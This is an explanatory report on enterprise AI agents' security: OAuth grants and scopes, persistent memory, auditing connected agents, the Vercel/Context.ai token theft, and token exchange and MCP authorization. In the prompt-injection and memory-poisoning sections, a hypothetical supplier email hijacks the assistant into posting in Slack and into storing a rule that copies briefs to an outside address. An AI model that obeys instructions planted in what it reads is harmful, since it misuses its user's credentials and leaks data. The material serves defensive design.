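# Inherited OAuth Tokens and Persistent Memory as Security Risks in Enterprise AI Agents

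## How an enterprise agent gets access and keeps memories

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It searches a mailbox, opens a document or posts a message, and uses each result to choose the next step. Companies connect these agents to systems their staff already use, such as Slack, Gmail, SharePoint (for files) and internal APIs, which the company's own programs use to exchange data. An agent usually gets permission to act in these systems from an employee through OAuth, a standard that lets one application get limited access to an account in another without learning the password. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and read in later ones.

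Both features create security problems that make each other worse. Credentials can leak. An outsider can plant text that the agent follows as if its user had written it. If the agent saves that text to memory, it may act on the text weeks later, even after someone has deleted the original message.

Ordinary software also holds credentials, but agents differ in the input they act on, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body. A conventional program acts on button clicks and completed forms, which leave a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent has to infer the user's intent from free text, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

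### One request from start to finish

Maya is a hypothetical employee in a company's finance department. Her AI assistant has four connectors, which are software links that let an agent read or act in another system. They connect it to Slack, Gmail, SharePoint and the internal API for the company's invoice records. On Tuesday, she asks the assistant to prepare a brief on Thursday's meeting with a supplier and answer the supplier's last email.

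The software around the model first assembles a text from Maya's request, the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored memories that look relevant. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, here a mail search for the supplier's name. The Gmail connector attaches Maya's credential, sends the search to Google and returns the matching messages. The software adds these messages to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats for the contract in SharePoint, a Slack thread about a late delivery and the unpaid invoices in the internal API. Then the model writes the brief and makes one more call to send the reply from Maya's address.

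In the usual design, the connector handles the credential and never passes it to the model. But the model chooses which call to make, and its choice depends on everything in its context, including paragraphs the supplier wrote.

### Connecting Gmail

Without OAuth, an application that wanted to read Maya's mail would need her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that defines the current system, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The application has to store the password, which gives it far more access than it needs. Maya cannot revoke that access without changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. A break-in at any one of these applications exposes her whole account.

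OAuth separates the parties instead. Maya is the "resource owner", the assistant is the "client", Gmail is the "resource server" that holds the data, and Google's login service is the "authorization server" that issues credentials. The common way through is the authorization-code flow:

1. Maya clicks a button to connect Gmail. The assistant sends her browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
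2. Google has her log in on its own page and shows a consent screen. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the screen carries the application's name and logo, its privacy policy and terms of service, and the requested scopes. Google records her answer in her account's list of permissions. This record is the OAuth grant.
3. Google sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary string that is of no use for reading mail.
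4. The assistant's server contacts Google directly, identifies itself and exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token. Google also returns the list of scopes that Maya approved, which may be shorter than the list the assistant asked for.
5. The connector puts the access token in the header of each request to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation, and then returns the mail.
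6. When the access token expires, the connector presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Maya does not have to do anything.

Google sends a code through Maya's browser, rather than the tokens themselves, because other software might see what passes through the browser. The tokens go straight from Google to the assistant's server. The exchange also lets Google verify which application is collecting them. Newer deployments add a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which, as South explains, protects against interception of the code. The program that redeems the code must show that it began the login.

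The assistant sends the access token with each request. This token usually expires quickly, often after about an hour, though platforms set their own limits. The refresh token lasts longer, and the assistant sends it only to the authorization server, never to Gmail. In return, that server can issue new access tokens with the same or narrower scopes, which is why the assistant still works when Maya comes back from a two-week holiday. An application that runs on a server normally has to authenticate itself as well when it presents a refresh token, so a thief would need more than the token. Someone who had broken into the application's server, however, would probably find its credentials there too.

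Access tokens are typically bearer tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it without proving control of a cryptographic key. This definition comes from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to Hardt's standard with the same main title. If Maya's token turns up in a log file, anyone who finds it can read her mail until the token expires or someone revokes it. Google therefore advises developers not to put tokens in web addresses, which tend to end up in logs.

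Gmail's check in step 5 is also narrow. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "send", from its operands, such as the recipient and the text. Ordinary scopes cover only operators. A scope that lets the assistant send mail therefore lets it send any message to anyone, and Gmail can't distinguish the reply Maya wanted from any other message the scope permits.

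### Permissions for a user and permissions for an application

Maya's grant is a delegated permission, which means the assistant acts for a signed-in user and can't access more than she can. An organization can also give permissions to the application itself, with no user present. Microsoft's example of the difference is `Files.Read.All`. As a delegated permission, it lets the assistant read the files Maya can open, but as an application permission it covers every file in the tenant, the organization's whole Microsoft 365 environment. A reviewer therefore has to check a permission's type as well as its name.

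Users can approve delegated access to their own data, but Microsoft reserves many of the more powerful delegated permissions for administrators. Administrators can also consent for the entire organization. If one does, Maya may never see a consent screen. An administrator or the API's owner generally has to approve application permissions. Once an application has such a permission, it has unconstrained access to everything the permission covers, according to Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*. Google's nearest equivalent is the service account, which belongs to the application and needs no user's consent.

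A delegated permission limits what the assistant can reach, but the receiving system may not be able to tell the assistant from the user. Under impersonation, the agent acts with the user's token and the system records only the user, so an email that the assistant sent on its own initiative looks like one that Maya wrote. Under on-behalf-of delegation, the token names both Maya and the agent. South finds that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and recommends on-behalf-of delegation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right. The others run agents on credentials inherited from people or on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that several programs use.

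Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for attaching data sources and tools to AI applications. An MCP client inside the assistant connects to an MCP server, which offers data to read and tools to call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies the code flow described above to servers that clients reach over the web, with an access token in every request, but leaves authorization optional. The MCP server often has to log in to the system behind it as well, and South found in 2025 that this step often relied on custom arrangements.

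### What the agent keeps between sessions

By default, an agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Software outside the model can add persistent memory in three steps. During or after a conversation, the software selects something to keep, often because the model proposed it. It then stores the item in a file or database tied to the user. In a later session, it retrieves the items that look relevant and adds them to the text the model reads. The model therefore reads these memories along with Maya's new request and tends to treat them as established facts.

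The simplest form of memory is an explicit list. Maya tells the assistant that she wants her briefs on one page, and the assistant adds an entry. Microsoft's Copilot shows a "Memory updated" notice when this happens and, according to Microsoft, later merges related entries and updates old ones. Some assistants also add entries without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories include both details that a user asks ChatGPT to remember and details that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context.

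Other systems infer facts from a series of conversations and store them without being asked. One might record, for example, that Maya handles supplier payments. Microsoft notes that Copilot may update or discard older details as it learns what is helpful to retain. ChatGPT's newer memory likewise maintains a running summary of relevant context. Maya can read and correct such a summary where the product shows one, but she cannot treat it as complete, because OpenAI cautions that it may omit details the memory can still draw on.

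A third design keeps past conversations and searches them when they seem useful. ChatGPT has been able to refer to all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, though it does not search them for every response. In practice, this design overlaps with extraction. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes the "chat history" part of memory as insights that ChatGPT gathers from earlier chats, so a user who turns the feature on may be getting both search and extraction.

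For security, the most important property of these stores is that an entry can remain after its source is deleted. In both Copilot and ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Copilot keeps its memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where saved ones stay until the user removes them. Memories can also come from text the user didn't write. OpenAI lists content from connected applications, including Gmail, as a possible source, depending on the plan and region. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but does not remove past conversations that used its content. A sentence from a stranger's email could therefore enter the assistant's memories about Maya and remain there after the email is deleted.

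### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the supplier's last email includes, below the signature, a request for AI assistants to post a joke about the weather in the finance team's Slack channel. When Maya asks for her brief, the assistant searches her email, reads the request along with the rest of the message, and posts the joke. This puzzles her colleagues but does no harm.

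This is called indirect prompt injection. An agent reads content with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if its user had given them. It works because Maya's request and the supplier's email both reach the model as text. Developers can mark the source of each part of the text and train models to ignore commands in retrieved material, but the model still has to tell them apart each time and can make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted because instructions embedded in tool results or web pages can steer what it does with its credentials.

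The joke also shows an older problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for their own ends. The supplier has no account in the company's Slack and could not have posted there, but the assistant could because Maya had connected it. Slack's check worked as designed, since the token was valid and its scope covered posting, but that check doesn't determine who originated the request. Every step would have worked the same way if the line had asked the assistant to send the supplier a competitor's contract from SharePoint.

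### Token theft, agent hijacking and memory poisoning

In token theft, an attacker obtains the credential and uses it without the agent. The attacker might take Maya's tokens from a breached server at the assistant's vendor and then query Gmail from another computer. The language model is not involved, so training it to resist malicious instructions would not help. The tokens' scopes limit what the thief can do, and the thief's access ends when the tokens expire or are revoked.

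In agent hijacking, the attacker steers the agent, which uses its own valid credential, as the weather joke did on a small scale. The attacker never sees the token, and the requests come from the assistant's usual servers, which makes them harder to tell from normal work. Replacing the token achieves little, because a hijacked agent can use the new one just as well. The attack depends on the malicious text being in the model's context, so it normally ends with the session, unless the email stays in the mailbox and turns up in another search.

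Memory poisoning removes that limit because the attacker gets the agent to store false information or malicious instructions in its persistent memory. For example, the supplier's email might lead the assistant to record, as one of Maya's preferences, that a copy of every meeting brief should go to an outside address. She deletes the email the same afternoon. Three weeks later she asks for a brief on a different supplier, and the assistant retrieves the preference and sends the copy using a valid token. The assistant has been hijacked again without a new message from the attacker. Experiments are needed to measure how often such attacks succeed, which depends on what the agent will write to memory and when it retrieves it.

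A false fact in memory can misdirect the assistant just as an instruction can. If the memory holds the wrong bank account number for a supplier, the assistant may put that number into a payment request while trying to do exactly what Maya asked. Inspecting the model would not reveal the cause in either case. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about agents generally, noting that attackers can inject prompts, steal credentials and abuse tool access without changing the underlying model.

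The poisoned entry cannot send mail by itself. Memory stores instructions and facts, and the token gives the agent authority to act on them, so repairing one leaves the other unchanged. If Maya's administrator revokes the Gmail token, the copies stop, but the entry stays in memory. When Maya reconnects Gmail the following week and approves the same scopes, the agent can send the next brief to the outside address again.

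## Find the connected agents and list what each one inherits

An inventory of agents starts with the systems that hold the data, because each keeps a record of the applications that can access it. Maya's company can export these records from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail; Microsoft Entra, the login and permissions service behind SharePoint; Slack; and the gateway in front of the internal APIs. All four records have gaps, and some agents appear in none of them, so the reviewer also has to look for agents that employees connected in other ways.

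### Export the grants from each platform

Google's Admin console lists the applications that have accessed the company's Google data, and an administrator can download the list as a spreadsheet. It includes each application's name, client ID (the identifier Google assigns when a developer registers an application), number of users and scopes. New entries typically appear 24 to 48 hours after a user clicks Allow. The list may be long, because by default Google lets users sign in to any third-party application and share any data that the administrator has not restricted.

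The list gives the number of users but not their names. The administrator can find names in the log described in Google's *OAuth log events*, which records who authorized which application and with what scopes. However, Google keeps these entries for six months, according to its *Data retention and lag times*, so a grant that Maya made last year will have no entry. For older grants, Google offers a query that returns the tokens a single user has issued to outside applications. A script can run it for each employee.

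Google shows no scopes for its own applications. Only the more expensive Workspace editions log the calls an application makes, so on cheaper ones the administrator can see that an assistant may read mail but not whether it did. The log has fields for an AI agent's name and product, but the product field so far works only for agents built in Google's Workspace Studio, so a third-party assistant looks like any other application. The reviewer should also export the separate page for domain-wide delegation, which lists service accounts that can act as any user in the company.

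Microsoft stores delegated and application permissions separately. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Report Delegated Permission Assignments for Users and Apps* (2024) explains how to check both the delegated permission grants and the "app role assignments", which hold the application permissions. A reviewer who exports only the delegated grants will miss applications that can read the whole tenant with no user present. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* gives the queries for a single application and lists Cloud Application Administrator as the minimum role.

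Each delegated grant in Entra lists the application, the API it may call, the scopes and a consent type. In Microsoft's sample record, the consent type is "AllPrincipals" and the field for an individual user is empty because an administrator consented for everyone. One record like this can cover thousands of employees. The reviewer needs the sign-in logs to learn whether anyone still uses the application.

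Slack lists installed apps separately for each workspace, so the reviewer has to check every workspace the company has. An app may hold its own token, tokens for many individual employees, or both. The reviewer has to open each app's entry and note the scopes for both kinds of token.

An API gateway is a server that receives requests to internal APIs, checks the key on each request and forwards it to the API. The list of keys exported from the gateway usually shows which team asked for each one, but a key's name can be years out of date. Someone may have created a key called "finance-reporting" for a nightly report and later pasted it into an agent's settings. Traffic logs can help reveal this, because a nightly report makes the same calls at the same hour, while an agent's calls vary and come mostly during working hours. The gateway has no record of programs that call an internal API directly.

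The reviewer then matches the four exports, since one assistant may appear under a different name in each. The reviewer should also check who publishes each application and whether the publisher still exists. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026), a report by a company that sells security software for email and cloud workspaces, describes an application named "gamma.com.ai" that employees at several of the company's customers had connected. They apparently mistook it for Gamma, a popular AI tool for presentations, but an unrelated developer had registered it. The report also found live grants for Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant that had already shut down.

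OAuth exports don't show whether an agent has persistent memory. The reviewer has to look up that setting on the assistant's administration page or in the user's account, or ask about it.

### Look for agents that employees connected themselves

Maya's colleagues may also connect work systems to personal agents they signed up for on their own. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes several ways employees make these connections. If an employee clicks through an OAuth consent screen for a work account, the grant shows up in the exports. Most of the other routes leave no grant.

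Some agents have their own browser and sign in with passwords the employee has saved there, so the application records an ordinary login by the employee. Other agents use API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived credentials a user creates in an application's settings. A local agent runs on the employee's laptop and can reach whatever the laptop can. The open-source agent OpenClaw works this way. Meta's Muse has had a Mac application since September 2026 that reads files, notes, calendars and email with the user's permission. AI browsers can read any page the employee has open, including pages from the internal invoice system.

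Different kinds of agents call for different searches. Device-management software can list the programs and browser extensions on company laptops. Login records can reveal an employee who seems to sign in from a cloud provider's data center. Many applications let administrators list the personal access tokens their users have created. None of these searches will find an agent on a home computer that logs in through an ordinary home connection.

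A company can also miss a connection that an employee makes between two outside services, such as an assistant and an online wiki. In Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email*, Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to the OAuth standard, explains that this connection is not visible in the company's own login service unless the wiki exposes it. Many smaller vendors have never built an administrator's page that shows these connections.

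Asking employees which agents they use takes little effort and reveals connections that logs miss, provided that people don't expect to be punished for answering. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by Okta, which sells login and identity software, asked workers why they used unapproved AI tools. The most common reason, at 80%, was that their own accounts were easier to use, and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. Only 6% had not known they needed approval. An offer to approve useful agents quickly would therefore probably uncover more agents than a reminder of the rules.

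### What the agent inherits on each platform

The same read permission can cover a new employee's nearly empty mailbox or ten years of an executive's mail, so a scope's name is little help in estimating how much data an agent can reach.

Gmail scopes differ mainly in the operations they allow. According to Google's list, `gmail.readonly` lets an application view messages and settings, and `gmail.send` lets it send messages. `gmail.modify` lets it read, compose and send, but immediate permanent deletion requires the full-access scope. `gmail.metadata` lets it see labels and headers but not message bodies. A few add-on scopes work only while the user is running the add-on, so they would not suit an assistant that has to search a mailbox by itself.

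None of these scopes has a date limit. Maya wanted help with Thursday's meeting, but the assistant can read everything in her mailbox back to her first day at the company, including her salary negotiations. The reviewer should also watch for `gmail.settings.basic`, which lets an application create filters. These filters keep sorting or deleting incoming mail after the agent's session ends.

Slack issues two main types of token to apps. A user token lets an app act for the employee who approved it. Within the token's scopes, the app can reach the public channels, private channels and direct messages that the employee can see, and messages sent with the token appear under the employee's name. A bot token is tied to the app's own identity in the workspace. The bot generally reads only the channels that someone has added it to, posts under its own name, and keeps working after the person who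 installed it leaves the company.

A bot token usually gives access to less than Maya's user token would, but it can leak information in a different way. If someone adds the bot to a private channel about planned layoffs, a colleague outside that channel could ask the bot a question elsewhere and get an answer drawn from the channel's messages, unless the vendor's software checks what the person asking is allowed to see. The register should therefore list each bot's channels as well as its scopes.

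In SharePoint, the assistant has delegated access, so Maya's own rights still limit what it can do. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the effective permission as the intersection of the application's permissions and the user's.

Maya can probably open far more than she knows. Perhaps someone shared a folder of board papers with the whole company in 2019 and never changed the setting. Maya has no link to the folder and no reason to look for it. But her assistant searches by topic, and when she asks about a supplier, it may return a board paper on plans to drop that supplier. The permission hasn't changed since 2019, but the assistant makes the file much easier to find. To check what else she can open, a reviewer can work with Maya to search SharePoint from her account for words such as "salary" or "confidential".

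An agent that calls an internal API often isn't limited even to the user's own rights. Many companies connect an agent through a service account that several programs share, and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that 21% of organizations use shared credentials or broad service accounts for agents' access. The API checks the account's permissions without identifying Maya as the person making the request. If she may see only her own department's invoices but the account can read all of them, the assistant can show her the rest. Any limit has to come from the software around the agent, which must correctly check every call against Maya's rights.

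### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal systems. The intruder got in through an AI tool that one employee had connected to a work account. Context.ai, the tool's developer, gave its version of events in *Security Update* (2026).

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a self-serve product for individual users. Its agents helped build documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in the user's other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

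*The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, traces the break-in to about February 2026, when credential-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. In March the intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai noticed, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to users of the suite before the shutdown. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

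According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there moved into an internal Vercel environment. Neither company has explained how a stolen token led to control of the whole Workspace account. One guess is that access to the mailbox was enough, since password resets and login links arrive there.

Inside Vercel, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading its value later, but Trend Micro notes that this setting was off by default. The intruder obtained unmarked variables, and the marked ones appear to have stayed safe.

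Vercel first identified a limited subset of customers as affected and told them to replace their credentials. A wider review of its logs found a small number of additional affected accounts, and a few customer accounts with signs of an apparently unrelated compromise. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that the intruder had not tampered with Vercel's published software packages, which many developers build into their own programs. It closed the incident on October 16. A seller on a criminal forum claimed to have Vercel's source code and employee records too, but Trend Micro treats these claims as unverified.

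According to Trend Micro's corrected account, the intrusion began in February 2026 and lasted about two months. Some early accounts have the wrong dates, including Trend Micro's own April 20 version, which said the intrusion began in June 2024 and lasted about 22 months. When the company corrected the dates a day later, it also withdrew its description of the exposure as platform-wide, because the intruder had needed access to each customer team separately. The June 2024 date was impossible for this grant because Context.ai released the suite a year later.

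The breach was token theft, like the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025. Neither company reports hidden instructions or manipulation of Context.ai's agents. But the agents were the reason Context.ai held such broad tokens.

A list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included Context.ai, because the two companies had no contract. An OAuth grant to an application like Context.ai's should appear in Google's list of accessed applications. Vercel published the application's client ID and urged other Workspace administrators to check for it, because the theft may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations. An administrator with an up-to-date export of Google's list can check for the ID in about a minute.

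### How common unmanaged grants are

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products to manage such access. The Hacker News (2026) repeated a widely circulated claim in May that 80% of security leaders consider unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk. *Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the original figure from a Material Security survey of 45 security leaders. In that survey, 80% rated the priority of automating grant management, rather than the risk of unmanaged grants, as significant or critical. Another 45% (about 20 people) said they were neglecting the issue, and 33% (about 15 people) relied on manual processes.

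Larger surveys cover AI tools in general. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), produced for the data-management software company AvePoint, surveyed 750 respondents. It found that 17.6% of organizations could not tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. The figure for AI agents was 21.1%. Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, an identity-software company, surveyed 235 security leaders at large enterprises. Dataconomy reports that three-quarters of them had discovered unauthorized AI tools that had credentials or elevated access and that nobody was monitoring.

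Okta's March 2026 survey covered 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Ninety percent of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used, while 52% of the workers had used one without approval. Okta concludes that the executives' confidence is probably misplaced. That seems likely, but the survey did not match executives with workers at the same companies, so it can't show how many executives were wrong. All the workers surveyed had used AI in the previous three months, which would push the 52% up. The share ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. These figures count employees who pasted text into an unapproved chatbot, even if they never gave it access to anything.

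Material Security's report on its customers is based on counts of actual grants and covers 22,332 applications in 21 companies' Google Workspace environments. Nearly half the applications (47.2%) had gone unused for 90 days but still had access, and 24.5% held at least one scope in Google's most restricted class. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, a summary of the same research, lists 20 environments rather than 21 and gives a median of 1,760 grants per company.

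These companies had all bought a product for this problem, and Material Security selected a subset of them, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The data cover only Google Workspace, not Slack, Entra or internal APIs. The counts also do not fully support some of the report's claims. The report says over a thousand applications hold tokens for users who no longer exist, but it counted applications with past users and no current ones, which includes tools that people stopped using. It also says most AI applications arrived without formal approval, but a list of grants cannot establish this because a company may record its approvals elsewhere.

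The report also gets a time span wrong. It states that 91% of AI applications appeared within 16 months, but it counts those first seen since January 1, 2024, nearly two and a half years before it was published. The 91% may be right, but over the longer period it means slower growth than the report claims.

### The register for Maya's assistant

The reviewer takes the Gmail, Slack and SharePoint entries from the platforms' records. The gateway's export shows only a shared key for the internal API, so the finance systems team has to confirm that the assistant uses it. Maya opens the assistant's settings to check its memory. The completed register has one column for each connector.

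| | Gmail | Slack | SharePoint | Internal invoice API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Maya | Maya | IT department, which consented for all staff | Finance systems team |
| **Client** | Vendor's app, with Maya's token | Vendor's app, with Maya's user token | Vendor's app, with delegated access | Service account shared with two reporting programs |
| **Scopes** | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.send` | `search:read`, `chat:write` | `Files.Read.All` | None for individual users; the key covers invoices and payment requests |
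| **Readable data** | All of Maya's mail, of any date, and her mail settings | Public channels, plus Maya's private channels and direct messages | Every file Maya can open, including old folders shared with the whole company | All departments' invoices, though Maya may see only her own department's |
| **Possible actions** | Send any message to anyone as Maya | Post as Maya wherever she can post | Search and read | Create payment requests |
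| **Memory setting** | On, with automatic saving; one store for all four connectors | Same store | Same store | Same store |
| **Who can revoke it** | Maya or a Workspace administrator | Maya or a Slack administrator | An Entra administrator | The gateway administrator, which also stops the two reporting programs |

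## Choose whose authority the agent uses

The company can choose whose authority the agent uses for each system. For example, Maya's assistant reads her mail with her own token but reads invoices through an account it shares with two reporting programs. If someone finds a fraudulent payment request, the invoice API's log will show only the shared account, so an investigator will have to work out which of the three programs made the request, and for whom.

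| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | Whose permissions apply | What happens when Maya leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impersonation** | Maya | Maya's, within the token's scopes | The agent loses access once IT closes her account and revokes her tokens |
| **On-behalf-of delegation** | Maya and the agent | Maya's, within the token's scopes and any limits on the agent | The agent loses her authority but can still work for her colleagues |
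| **The agent's own identity** | The agent | The agent's | The agent keeps working and needs a new owner |
| **Shared service account** | The account | The account's | Nothing changes, and Maya may still have a copy of the key |

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation, but many real tokens fall between the two. An ordinary OAuth token often carries the application's client ID, but a vendor may run many agents under one ID. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore proposes that tokens identify the application, the person who gave authority and the agent using it in three separate fields. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

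A separate identity works well for an agent that needs the same data no matter who asks. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an enterprise agent that reads a fixed set of database tables under its own identity. Anyone who can question such an agent can in effect read those tables, so the company should give the agent access only to data that all its users may see. Shared accounts carry the same risk and also obscure which agent acted. They are still common; Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys.

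An employee's departure causes the most trouble for agents that work on a schedule. If the assistant prepares a report every Monday with Maya's authority, the reports stop when her account closes, which tempts companies to use a service account instead. South recommends giving a long-running agent a lasting identity that the company manages much like an employee's. When the company retires the agent, IT should delete that identity as well as revoke its tokens. Revoking the tokens alone may leave the agent's registration and its trusted connections to other systems in place.

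### Token exchange, step by step

Token exchange lets the assistant trade a token representing Maya for a new one intended for a particular system. For example, Maya's company might run its own authorization server and want the assistant to read invoices on her behalf.

1. Maya signs in, and the assistant's server receives a token that represents her.
2. The assistant's server contacts the authorization server and authenticates itself. It sends Maya's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also names the invoice API as the target and lists the scopes it wants.
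3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether this assistant may act for Maya. Her token can include a `may_act` field that identifies the assistant as an authorized actor.
4. If the policy allows it, the authorization server issues a new token for the invoice API. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The assistant presents the new token to the invoice API, which checks it and applies Maya's permissions.

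The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "invoice-api",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" },
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796121000
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the company's authorization server, and the audience ("aud") is the only system that should accept the token. The subject ("sub") is Maya, and the actor ("act") is her assistant. The token allows reading but not payment requests, and it expires at the time in "exp", given in seconds since the start of 1970.

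If the assistant leaves out the `actor_token`, it can get only an impersonation token. Even if it sends one, the authorization server might not include both identities in the token it issues, so a developer has to inspect an issued token to check. The invoice API must also record the `act` field, or its log will still show only Maya.

The standard lets a company decide whether applications must authenticate when they exchange tokens. Jones and colleagues warn that if the company omits this check, anyone who has stolen a token can trade it for others. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If an administrator revokes Maya's original token, the invoice token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation. This is a good reason to keep the new token's lifetime short.

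### Why an MCP server should not forward a token

The assistant may reach the invoice API through an MCP server, which then has to log in to the API. The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, forbids the server from forwarding the token that the assistant sent, even though that would be the easiest approach. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to accept only tokens meant for that server. To call another API, the server needs a separate token from that API's authorization server.

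The assistant names the MCP server in a `resource` parameter when it requests a token. The authorization server can then record that name as the token's audience, and the MCP server checks it on every request. Clients must always send the parameter, but some authorization servers don't support it, so a company should check that its own does.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the rule. If the servers for SharePoint, Slack and invoices all accepted the same token, an intruder who broke into one could use Maya's token at the other two. A client whose token worked directly at the invoice API could bypass the MCP server's controls, such as a rate limit. And when a server forwards tokens, the API's log may attribute the requests to a source other than that server, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

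Separate tokens also have a drawback. Token exchange can supply these tokens when one authorization server covers both the MCP server and the API. Otherwise, the MCP server may need its own grant from each employee, and it then stores many people's refresh tokens in one place. Context.ai held a similar collection when an intruder reached its systems.

An MCP server that connects to an outside service may use a single client ID for all its clients. Once Maya has approved that ID, the service may skip the consent screen the next time. An attacker could then register a new client with the MCP server, get Maya to click a link, and gain access she never approved. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each client.

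These rules don't cover an MCP server that runs on Maya's laptop. Such a server normally takes its credentials from the laptop's settings, so a reviewer has to inspect it separately.

### Connections that the company's login service approves

To bring connections between outside services into the company's view, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to have the company's login service, called the identity provider, approve each connection first. Vendors also call this pattern Cross-App Access. If Maya's assistant needed data from an online project tracker, the process would work as follows:

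1. Maya signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant returns this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the tracker.
3. The identity provider checks whether an administrator has approved the connection and with which scopes. If so, it issues a signed grant.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the tracker's own authorization server. That server already trusts the identity provider for logins, so it accepts the grant and issues an access token.

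Maya never sees the tracker's consent screen. The company gets a record of the connection and one place to refuse or end it. But withdrawing approval may stop only new tokens, since the tracker issued the current token and may accept it until it expires. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that once an administrator authorizes an MCP server, every employee's client connects to it automatically. One careless approval could connect an agent to thousands of mailboxes or file stores without its users having asked for the connection.

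The proposal was still an IETF working draft in May 2026. That version expired on November 22, as IETF drafts do after six months unless replaced. Some vendors have adopted it anyway. WorkOS reports that an MCP extension based on the draft became stable in June, with Okta as the first identity provider and Anthropic's Claude among the first clients. It lists Atlassian among the services that accept the grants and Slack among those adding support, but does not list Gmail or SharePoint. Atlassian described its support as a private beta, so administrators should confirm that a listed service is open to them.

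### What gets lost in a chain of agents

Maya's assistant might pass a supplier's contract to a document agent, which sends one clause to a translation agent. If each agent logs in with its own service account, SharePoint can identify only the document agent and can't apply Maya's permissions. The translation agent receives a request from the document agent, with no evidence that Maya wanted anything translated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) finds that existing policy engines typically reduce such a chain to its most recent caller.

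Token exchange can preserve the names of earlier agents. The new token names the current agent in its "act" field, which contains another "act" field naming the previous agent, and so on back to the first. An investigator can then see which agents handled the request. But Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to ignore the earlier agents when it decides whether to allow the request. For example, the invoice API could not use the nested fields to refuse a request that an unapproved agent had handled two steps earlier.

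When delegation chains cross company boundaries, the companies must also agree on what each side will trust. The IETF is developing a standard for carrying identity and authorization information between separate OAuth systems. IETF (2026) asked for final comments by May 11, and IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a later version from June. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well but currently has no general method for longer chains.

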